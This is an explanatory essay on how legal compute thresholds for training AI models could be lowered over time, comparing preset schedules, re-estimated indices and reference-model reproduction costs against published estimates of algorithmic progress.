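# Three ways to make an AI compute threshold fall: preset schedules, re-estimated indices and the cost of reproducing a reference model

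## Why a compute threshold might have to fall, and three ways to lower it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that legislators write into a law. If a developer uses more than that to train an AI model, extra legal duties apply to the model or the developer.

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that all the chips perform during its training. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP here is a count, but chip makers use nearly the same letters for a speed, in operations per second, and readers easily mix up the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

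The numbers in AI laws are much larger, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by four outside experts, including Heim, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two ways to calculate a model's total. One multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and working at 40 percent of it, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The other, which needs no chip records, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives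 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26.

### Why laws count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but they regulate its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, mainly because a developer can estimate this before training starts. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that no one can learn a model's capabilities until it has been trained, which may be too late. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check the compute figure without seeing trade secrets, and because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves small developers alone.

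A compute threshold is useful only if compute gives regulators some indication of capability. Scaling laws link the two. They are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute to train it. The link is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. The developer of a model above it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards the model needs.

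Heim and Koessler also disagree with the EU about which compute to count. The EU rule refers to cumulative compute, and a recital to the Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and, as of 2024, everything else usually used around 1 percent as much compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues found that the boundary between training phases was blurring, and recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters.

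### The thresholds in the law

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two common thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as consolidated at 27 July 2026. The provider must then notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

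The Commission has the power to change the threshold and has been under pressure to do so, mostly to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Based on an internal Commission note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The July text keeps the threshold at 10^25.

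The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above it, share the results of adversarial safety tests and report how they protected the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI statute of that year (SB 53) defines a frontier model by the same threshold, and New York's legislature also used it in the RAISE Act, which it passed that year.

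### How better algorithms wear the number down

Every calculation below starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027. Suppose that a developer on that day needs exactly 10^26 FLOP to build a model with some worrying capability. Suppose also that, as researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways to select data, the compute needed for the same capability falls to a third each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this historical rate from earlier measurements. A rival can then build an equally capable model with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2028 and with 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2029. If the rival uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2028, its model is as strong as one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, but it used only half the compute set by the legal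 threshold.

This is algorithmic progress, and the annual factor is the number by which the required compute is divided each year (3 in the example). The constant-capability level is the threshold that would cover the same capability as the original number did on its first day. In the example, it falls from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 and then to 1.1 × 10^25. It need not fall smoothly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

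Cheaper and faster chips let more people afford 10^26 operations, but they don't make a model trained with 10^26 operations more capable. For this reason, Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding in the EU text, which mentions "increased hardware efficiency" alongside algorithmic improvements as a ground for changing the threshold.

### Should the number fall or rise?

Heim and Koessler observe that lowering a threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep it tied to a given level of capability. Whether legislators should do this depends on why they chose the threshold. If they chose 10^26 because they were worried about what models trained with that much compute could do, the threshold has to fall, but if they wanted to watch the world's most advanced models, whatever those can do, it has to rise, because developers have been increasing training compute about fourfold each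 year.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. A threshold that starts at 10^26 in January 2027 and falls by a factor of 3 each year would be 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A frontier-relative threshold, set as a fixed fraction of the largest training run to date, could start at the same level, but if the fourfold annual growth held, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 by then and be more than a hundred times higher than the first.

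The EU Act leans towards tracking the frontier, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, arguing that legislators who had a particular date in mind would have named it. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to stop trying to follow a fixed capability and instead raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would review the threshold twice a year and expect it to rise with the scale of training. Their main reason is that regulators can examine only so many models properly, and by their projection the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was growing fast.

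Erben and colleagues also object that a falling threshold would cover old models. A model trained in January 2027 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a fifth of the compute that the worrying capability requires at that time. Two years later, the threshold has dropped to 1.1 × 10^25, and the old, weak model is above it. The objection is sound, but it has a fairly simple answer, which they mention as an extra complication. The law can apply to each model the threshold that was in force when its developer trained it. Any of the falling designs would need a rule of this kind.

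They leave open whether a threshold should identify the first models to cross it, so that regulators learn what is coming, or cover every model at a particular capability level, which would mean lowering it. They also say the threshold would have to fall even under their own approach if algorithmic gains outpaced the growth of training runs. Otherwise, they would use other legal means to handle the spread of older capabilities and lower the threshold only as a last resort. One such means is the Commission's power to designate individual models, but unlike a threshold, it requires somebody to notice each model first.

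The objection with the most political weight is that a falling threshold would come to cover small developers. As algorithms improve, startups and academic groups can reach capabilities that only the richest companies could reach before. MIRI puts the cost of a training run of 10^24 FLOP at around $1 million. At that price, a run at the threshold would cost about $100 million in January 2027, about $11 million in January 2029 and little more than $1 million in January 2031, and cheaper chips would lower the later sums further. A law written for the largest companies would cover a university laboratory with a good grant within four years. Oversight would also cost more, because there would be more notifications to read.

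Those who favour a falling threshold answer that the risk comes from a model's capability, whatever the size of its developer. If a model that cost 100 million dollars to train could help someone build a weapon, so could an equally capable model that cost 11 million, and more people could afford to train one. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the force of this argument. They write that regulators may raise a threshold to spare smaller actors, but that doing so means accepting a higher level of risk for society.

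This answer is stronger for capability than for risk, because the risk from a given capability can change. Society may adapt as people patch their software and defenders get AI tools, so a model that caused alarm in 2027 may be unremarkable in 2030. For this reason Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. That limit holds only if other conditions do not get worse. They list the number and skill of malicious actors among the things that can change, and if those grow, the compute at which a model becomes dangerous could fall faster than algorithmic progress alone would lower it. The constant-capability level is therefore a reasonable default for a law that aims at fixed capabilities, but regulators still have to use their own judgement about risk, which no formula can replace.

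### Early calls for a falling limit

Some of the first people to ask for a falling limit wanted a ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling over the years as training algorithms became more efficient, but he gave no rate or formula. A draft treaty for a global compute cap proposed a similar ban, starting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would review that figure at least once a year, because the drafters expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time.

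MIRI's draft agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The parties could change both numbers. The agreement would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, to slow the progress that makes a fixed threshold less effective. Scher and colleagues justify this restriction with the same annual factor of 3. Without it, inspectors would have to monitor chip clusters a third as large each year to limit capability to the same degree. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the drafters think is neither clearly feasible nor right. Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would probably work from a list of permitted methods. Developers could keep using algorithms that existed before the agreement, and a newer one would be a sign of forbidden research.

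MIRI still had to allow for progress before the agreement takes effect, which it imagined would take one to two years. If progress triples what a given amount of compute can do each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then be worth three to nine times as much as when MIRI wrote the proposal. This is one of several reasons it gives for starting with a low threshold. MIRI acknowledges that the threshold is still a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs.

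Freezing research into better training methods to keep a reporting threshold accurate would be far out of proportion for the notification laws now in force, and no legislator will do it. Regulators have to accept algorithmic progress and decide how to adjust the threshold for it.

### Numbers that officials revise and numbers that move by rule

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a threshold up to date. Legislators can set a value and have regulators revise it, or they can write a rule that updates it automatically. Their two examples of such a rule set the threshold at the compute of the largest model at any given time, or at one tenth of that. Both thresholds follow the largest training run, so both would normally rise, and neither responds to algorithmic progress. They add that even with a rule, regulators should keep the power to step in when they learn more about which models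 are risky.

So far, legislators have relied on officials to revise thresholds. The EU leaves the change to the Commission, the 2023 US order left it to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's statute, as enacted, asks a state department for yearly advice on whether to update its definitions. None of the three lowers the number automatically, and no other AI law seems to, so the designs below are proposals without a working example in AI law. Each would adjust the threshold by rule and is meant to follow the constant-capability level down.

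A **preset schedule** puts the whole decline into the law in advance. Legislators choose an annual factor *a*, and the threshold *t* years after 1 January 2027 is

T(t) = 10^26 / a^t

With *a* = 3, the law would list thresholds of 3.3 × 10^25 for January 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 for January 2029. Nobody has to measure anything afterwards, but the schedule will be wrong if the guess for *a* is wrong.

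A **re-estimated index** leaves the size of each cut open until someone has measured it. At each review a public body estimates *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since the last review, and divides the old threshold by it:

T(new) = T(old) / g

If the body found a factor of 2 for 2027 and a factor of 4 for 2028, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10^25 and then to 1.25 × 10^25. The threshold would then depend on the quality of the measurements and on who makes them.

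A **reference-model threshold** does without a rate. The law names an existing model *M*, and the threshold equals its reproduction cost, the training compute that a developer would need today to build a model that matches it:

T(t) = R_M(t)

Suppose that *M* took 10^26 FLOP to train and that by January 2029 a developer could match it with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone has to decide what counts as a match, and someone has to estimate the compute even if no developer has published a matching run.

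### Three tests

The designs can do well or badly in different respects, and three of these matter most for how a threshold works in practice.

Predictability is how far ahead a developer can know which threshold will apply to a training run. Developers need a lot of notice. Erben and colleagues estimate that infrastructure planning starts 3 to 12 months before training and that the run itself typically takes 2 to 6 months, so up to a year and a half can pass between the first plans and the finished model. If the constant-capability level falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of about 5 in a year and a half. A developer who plans a run comfortably below the threshold could find it well above the threshold by the time it finishes, unless the law fixes the applicable number early.

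Accuracy is how close the threshold stays to the constant-capability level, measured as the ratio of the threshold to that level. At a ratio of 1, the law covers exactly the capability it started with. Above 1, it misses some models with that capability, and below 1, it also covers weaker ones. For example, a schedule might start at 10^26 and assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. If the true factor is 4, the threshold after two years is 1.1 × 10^25 and the constant-capability level is 6.3 × 10^24, a ratio of about 1.8.

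Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a developer to shift the threshold, or to end up on the side of it that the developer prefers, without giving up any capability. Erben and colleagues raise this problem for thresholds tied to the largest known training runs, where leading laboratories might choose what to disclose, and when, to influence the number. The same incentive applies to any design that relies on measured progress, because a company that keeps its most efficient methods secret keeps measured progress low and the threshold high.

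## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has been falling

All three designs try to track algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers record when published models came out, how much compute their developers used and how well they perform, then estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. Leading developers often keep their compute figures secret, so the data are thin. The best-known central estimates are that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 a year. They differ partly because of error and partly because the researchers measured different things.

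### Prediction error, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the measurement behind the annual factor of 3 in the worked example. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231. For each they knew the prediction error, which is how badly the model guesses the next word in passages from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. A known scaling law relates this error L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D (A, B, α and β are constants):

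L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues added time to the formula. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, at constant growth rates, which they fitted to the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates for parameters and tokens add up to the growth rate for compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error has a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

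The figure covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. The fitted trend also adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, so they were wary of extending the trend. Their formula also treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an overview of the existing estimates. With updated data, the overview puts the interval around the 2024 estimate at 1.5 to 64 times a year.

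### Benchmark scores, to 2025

Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The best models score near the top of most benchmarks within a year or two, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to place every model and benchmark on one scale, much as a chess rating system can rate both players and puzzles. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

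They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had built with the same methods and data. Usable data existed for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

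The estimated rate depends heavily on k. With b rising by 0.3 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year if k is 0.20 (Llama 2) and by a factor of 12 if k is 0.12 (Llama 3.1). Across the three families, the 95 percent intervals run from 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave a factor of 2.7 a year, though this method probably biases the rate downwards. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a factor of 20.

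### Catching up with older models, 2023 to 2025

Also in December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured the decline more directly. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher identified the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line to these models. The slope of the line gives the annual factor for that score.

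The slopes range from a factor of 2.1 a year at one score to about 30,000 at another, and each line is based on between two and eight models. The median is 16 a year. The average is 57 using weights that Scher chose by judgement, which the title rounds to 60. Scher warns that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes, and expects the true rate to be about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The later one came seven and a half months after the first and did better with a tenth of the compute, which is a rate of at least 40 a year.

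A critic replied under the post that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method overestimated progress. Even so, Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected someone to match that score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026, a twentieth as much, and the critic expected 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth.

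### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers can get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. It is harder to measure because it depends on what developers would have achieved if they had used today's compute with older methods. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the capability is achievable, may know some of the leader's methods, and can train on the output of the leader's model.

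The constant-capability level by definition measures later developers catching up with the first. But Scher's lines start from the compute that the first developer happened to use, which may be more than anyone needed. Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, so a line that starts at Grok 3 counts its developer's excess compute as progress.

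Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. All the models were scored on the same set of hard multiple-choice questions. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

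They also tracked the compute of the smallest model that reached a modest score, first passed in January 2023. It fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those falls took until March 2025, the annual factors are about 6 and about 60. So a single dataset can give an annual factor of 3.5, 6 or 60, depending on whether one measures the general advance, the best major developer or the best developer of any kind. Luck and error also tend to inflate the last two. Scher's early drafts gave 200 a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two models.

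Benchmark scores and prediction error also improve through different kinds of work. Developers can train for a benchmark, which raises the score faster than general ability. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results large developers publicise with those whose results they do not. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Scher adds that the Artificial Analysis index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that nobody trained models for two years earlier. This makes older models look weaker than they did at the time, and progress look faster.

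Training after the main run also makes the estimates harder to compare. Fine-tuning and reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, raise benchmark scores. The 2024 estimate leaves them out. The two benchmark estimates from December 2025 include much of the benefit, but their compute figures mostly cover only the main run. Scher thinks the missing compute is below 10 percent for nearly all the models, except Grok 4. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher considers this unimportant for dangerous uses because even a long answer costs little compared with many attackers' budgets. The critic replied that the cost does matter for useful work at the limit of what models can do.

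Finally, a small model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI's overview, the language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual counts leave out the teacher's compute, so distillation appears as a large efficiency gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis, although developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. When they put these models back, which also gave them a fourth family of models for estimating k, their estimate was 5 a year instead of 6. Scher kept distilled models because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. Lawmakers who choose the reference-model design must separately decide whether to count the teacher's compute.

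### Estimates in 2026 and what they do to 10^26

Ho's best guess in the 2026 overview is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This counts all training compute, including that used after the main run. The figure is a personal judgement based on the earlier estimates, and Ho suggests it could easily change.

Other publications this year mostly repeat older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used the 8.4-month halving time for training. It also gives a factor of 3.22 a year (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75) for the fall in the price of running a model at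 a fixed score, after an adjustment for cheaper chips. This figure's similarity to the older training figure is partly coincidence, but a legislator could easily think one confirms the other.

The table applies the main central estimates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027.

| Annual factor | Source | Equivalent on 1 January 2029 | Equivalent reaches 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024), prediction error | 1.1 × 10^25 | March 2031 (4.2 years) |
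| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025), joined benchmarks | 2.8 × 10^24 | July 2029 (2.6 years) |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | January 2029 (2.0 years) |
| 16 | Scher, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | August 2028 (1.7 years) |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | February 2028 (1.1 years) |

After two years, the table's first and last rows differ by a factor of 400, and the intervals around the estimates are wider still. The equivalent would reach 10^24 FLOP after more than six and a half years at the low end of Scher's range (a 2-fold fall per year) and after about ten months at the high end (200-fold).

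### Whether the rate depends on the size of the run

Every row of the table assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a run of 10^24 FLOP as in one of 10^26. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had doubted this, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested it. The paper replaces the single factor with a function f(C), so that if an old method needs compute C to reach some prediction error, the new one needs C / f(C).

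They trained small language models and reversed known improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements since 2012 that they tested cut the compute needed at this size by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, which is higher because the improvements overlap. Including other studies' estimates for data and other changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76, far below the 22,000 in the 2024 study.

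Gundlach and colleagues think the size of the runs explains most of the gap. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design for language models, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute for either design. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, an early transformer's advantage was a factor of 352. The other improvement that grew with scale was a better division of the training budget between parameters and text, which gave a factor of 3.7 at that size. Counting all improvements, they account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. If they are right, no single annual factor is correct for both 10^23 and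 10^26 FLOP.

The rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2. The baseline for a threshold that starts in 2027 is the models of 2027, and gains measured against the designs of 2012 won't necessarily continue from there.

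The evidence is weaker than *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) implies when it describes progress so far as "largely biased toward large scales". Gundlach's largest run used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of 10^26, and the comparison with LSTMs extrapolates the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude even to reach 2023 levels. Gundlach's study also stops at 2023 and leaves out training after the main run. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to test the same question on published models but did not have enough data. Mertens and colleagues found a hint of the opposite, that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, but it was not statistically significant.

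If larger runs do gain more, the compute needed for a fixed capability also falls more slowly each year, because each reduction moves the capability to a smaller run, where the next reduction is smaller. Suppose a year's improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 5 at 10^26 FLOP and by a factor of 2 at 10^23, with a steady change in between. The compute needed for a capability that starts at 10^26 FLOP would then fall by a factor of 5 in the first year, 4.0 in the second and 3.4 in the third, reaching 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At a constant factor of 5, it would reach 8 × 10^23, about half as much. If smaller runs gain more, the fall would speed up.

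## Preset schedules: writing the decline rate into law

Legislators who fix the whole decline in advance can write it as an annual factor or as a halving time:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here T0 is the starting threshold, t is the time since the start date and h is the halving time, in the same unit as t. If h is in months, the threshold falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. A factor of 3 a year corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 to 3.6 months. The example below uses 8 months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from prediction error. The threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

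### Drafting choices

The halving time matters most, but legislators also have to decide how the number moves between dates. On a continuous curve, the threshold would fall by about 0.3 percent a day, and two runs that started a week apart would face slightly different numbers. A table of dates is easier to read. With yearly steps it would look like this:

| From 1 January | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|
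| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 2031 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2032 | 5.5 × 10^23 |

With yearly steps, the threshold stays fixed while algorithms improve, so by 31 December it is 2.8 times as high as the curve. Half-yearly steps reduce that gap to a factor of 1.7 and monthly steps to 1.09. Legislators can also put any numbers they like in a table, such as large cuts at first and smaller ones later, which a single halving time doesn't allow. That would matter if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods save proportionally less compute in smaller runs.

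The law also has to say which date determines the threshold for each model. If it is the day training starts, a developer can look up the threshold before the run. If it is the day training ends, a delay of a few weeks could move a model from below the threshold to above it.

Without a floor, the schedule eventually covers almost everyone. After fifteen halvings in ten years, the threshold would be 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 could perform in about sixteen weeks at peak speed. A floor of 10^24 FLOP would stop the decline in 2031. The threshold would then be fixed again, with the same problem as the original, but legislators may accept this to spare small laboratories.

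An expiry date limits how far ahead legislators have to guess. They also need to specify whether the last number then stays in force, the threshold returns to 10^26, or officials take over setting it. If the last number stays, the threshold stops falling on the expiry date whether or not the legislature has agreed on a new schedule.

Review clauses differ in how much power they give officials. Some only require a report to the legislature, while others let officials change the remaining numbers in the schedule, or require them to do so under stated conditions. Heim and Koessler think officials should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. Few legislatures could amend a law that often, so a schedule without a review clause would in practice stay as written for years.

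### What a developer can know in advance

Suppose a developer starts planning in January 2028 for a six-month run that will begin in January 2029. Before it orders any chips, it knows from the yearly table that the threshold on the starting day will be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP will be below the threshold and one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP will be above it.

A continuous curve is just as public but harder to plan around. The threshold falls to 10^25 in March 2029, while the developer is still training. If the law applies the threshold in force on the day training ends, a run of 10^25 FLOP that was below the threshold when it began will be above it when it ends in July, because the threshold will have fallen to 7.4 × 10^24.

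Advance notice is even more valuable where a developer needs permission to train. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license advanced AI models much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, would require authorisation before training any model planned above a large compute threshold. A developer that misjudged the threshold under such a law would have to stop training and apply for authorisation, whereas under a notification law it would only have to file some paperwork and run some tests.

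The remaining uncertainty is political, since the legislature can amend the schedule. Developers can't change the thresholds by hiding their methods, because the schedule doesn't depend on any measurement, but they can train a model before a scheduled cut.

### Three years of drift

By 1 January 2030 the threshold has halved four and a half times and stands at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether that is the right level depends on how fast algorithms have actually improved. The table gives the ratio of the threshold to the constant-capability level for five possible rates of improvement.

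| True annual factor | Constant-capability level, January 2030 | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 3 years | Ratio after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 43 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.5 | 44 | 550 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 5.7 | 180 | 5,800 |

If the true factor is 3, the schedule works very well. If it is 2, the threshold is about 2.8 times too low after three years, and developers have to report models trained with too little compute to have the worrying capability. If it is 6, a developer can by then build a model with that capability using 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, for about half a million dollars on MIRI's estimate. The developer could use nine times as much compute and still not have to report the model.

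The error compounds. If a is the true annual factor and s is the factor that legislators assumed, the ratio after t years is

T(t) / L(t) = (a / s)^t

where L(t) is the constant-capability level. With a = 6 and s = 2.8, the threshold becomes 2.1 times less accurate every year, and nothing in the formula stops this. The ratio stays at 1 only if a equals s exactly. Otherwise it grows without limit or shrinks towards zero, unless a floor or an expiry date intervenes.

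Other kinds of error are less serious. Uneven progress does no lasting harm if the schedule matches the average rate. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 4 in 2027 and by a factor of 2 in 2028, the threshold would be 1.4 times too high in January 2028 and correct again in January 2029. A single sudden advance leaves an error that lasts but doesn't grow. The transformer is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and another advance of that size would leave the threshold 7.2 times too high from then on.

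The schedule's formula depends only on time. Even if researchers proved in 2028 that the true factor is 6, the threshold for 2030 would still be 4.4 × 10^24 until the legislature amended it.

Legislators can't avoid the problem by choosing the halving time carefully, because the evidence supports very different choices. If they assumed a yearly factor of 10, Epoch AI's best guess, and the true factor was 3, the threshold would be 37 times too low after three years. If the two were reversed, it would be 37 times too high. A compromise of 5.5 is probably the best a legislator could do today with a three-year schedule, but the threshold would still be off by a factor of about 6 in either case.

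A schedule can be badly wrong and still be better than a fixed threshold. If the constant-capability level actually falls by a factor of 6 a year, a threshold left at 10^26 would be 216 times too high after three years, while one on the 8-month schedule would be 9.5 times too high. The schedule is proportionally closer to the constant-capability level than the fixed threshold whenever the true factor is above 1.7 a year. Most of the estimates are above 1.7, as is the whole 95 percent interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues originally gave for their rate.

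### A schedule that has held: hydrofluorocarbons

Legislators have written long declines into law before. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, or AIM Act, orders the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate when they leak. A five-row table in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code sets the whole schedule. It caps production and consumption each at 90 percent of a baseline through 2023, 60 percent from 2024, 30 percent from 2029, 20 percent from 2034 and 15 percent indefinitely from 2036.

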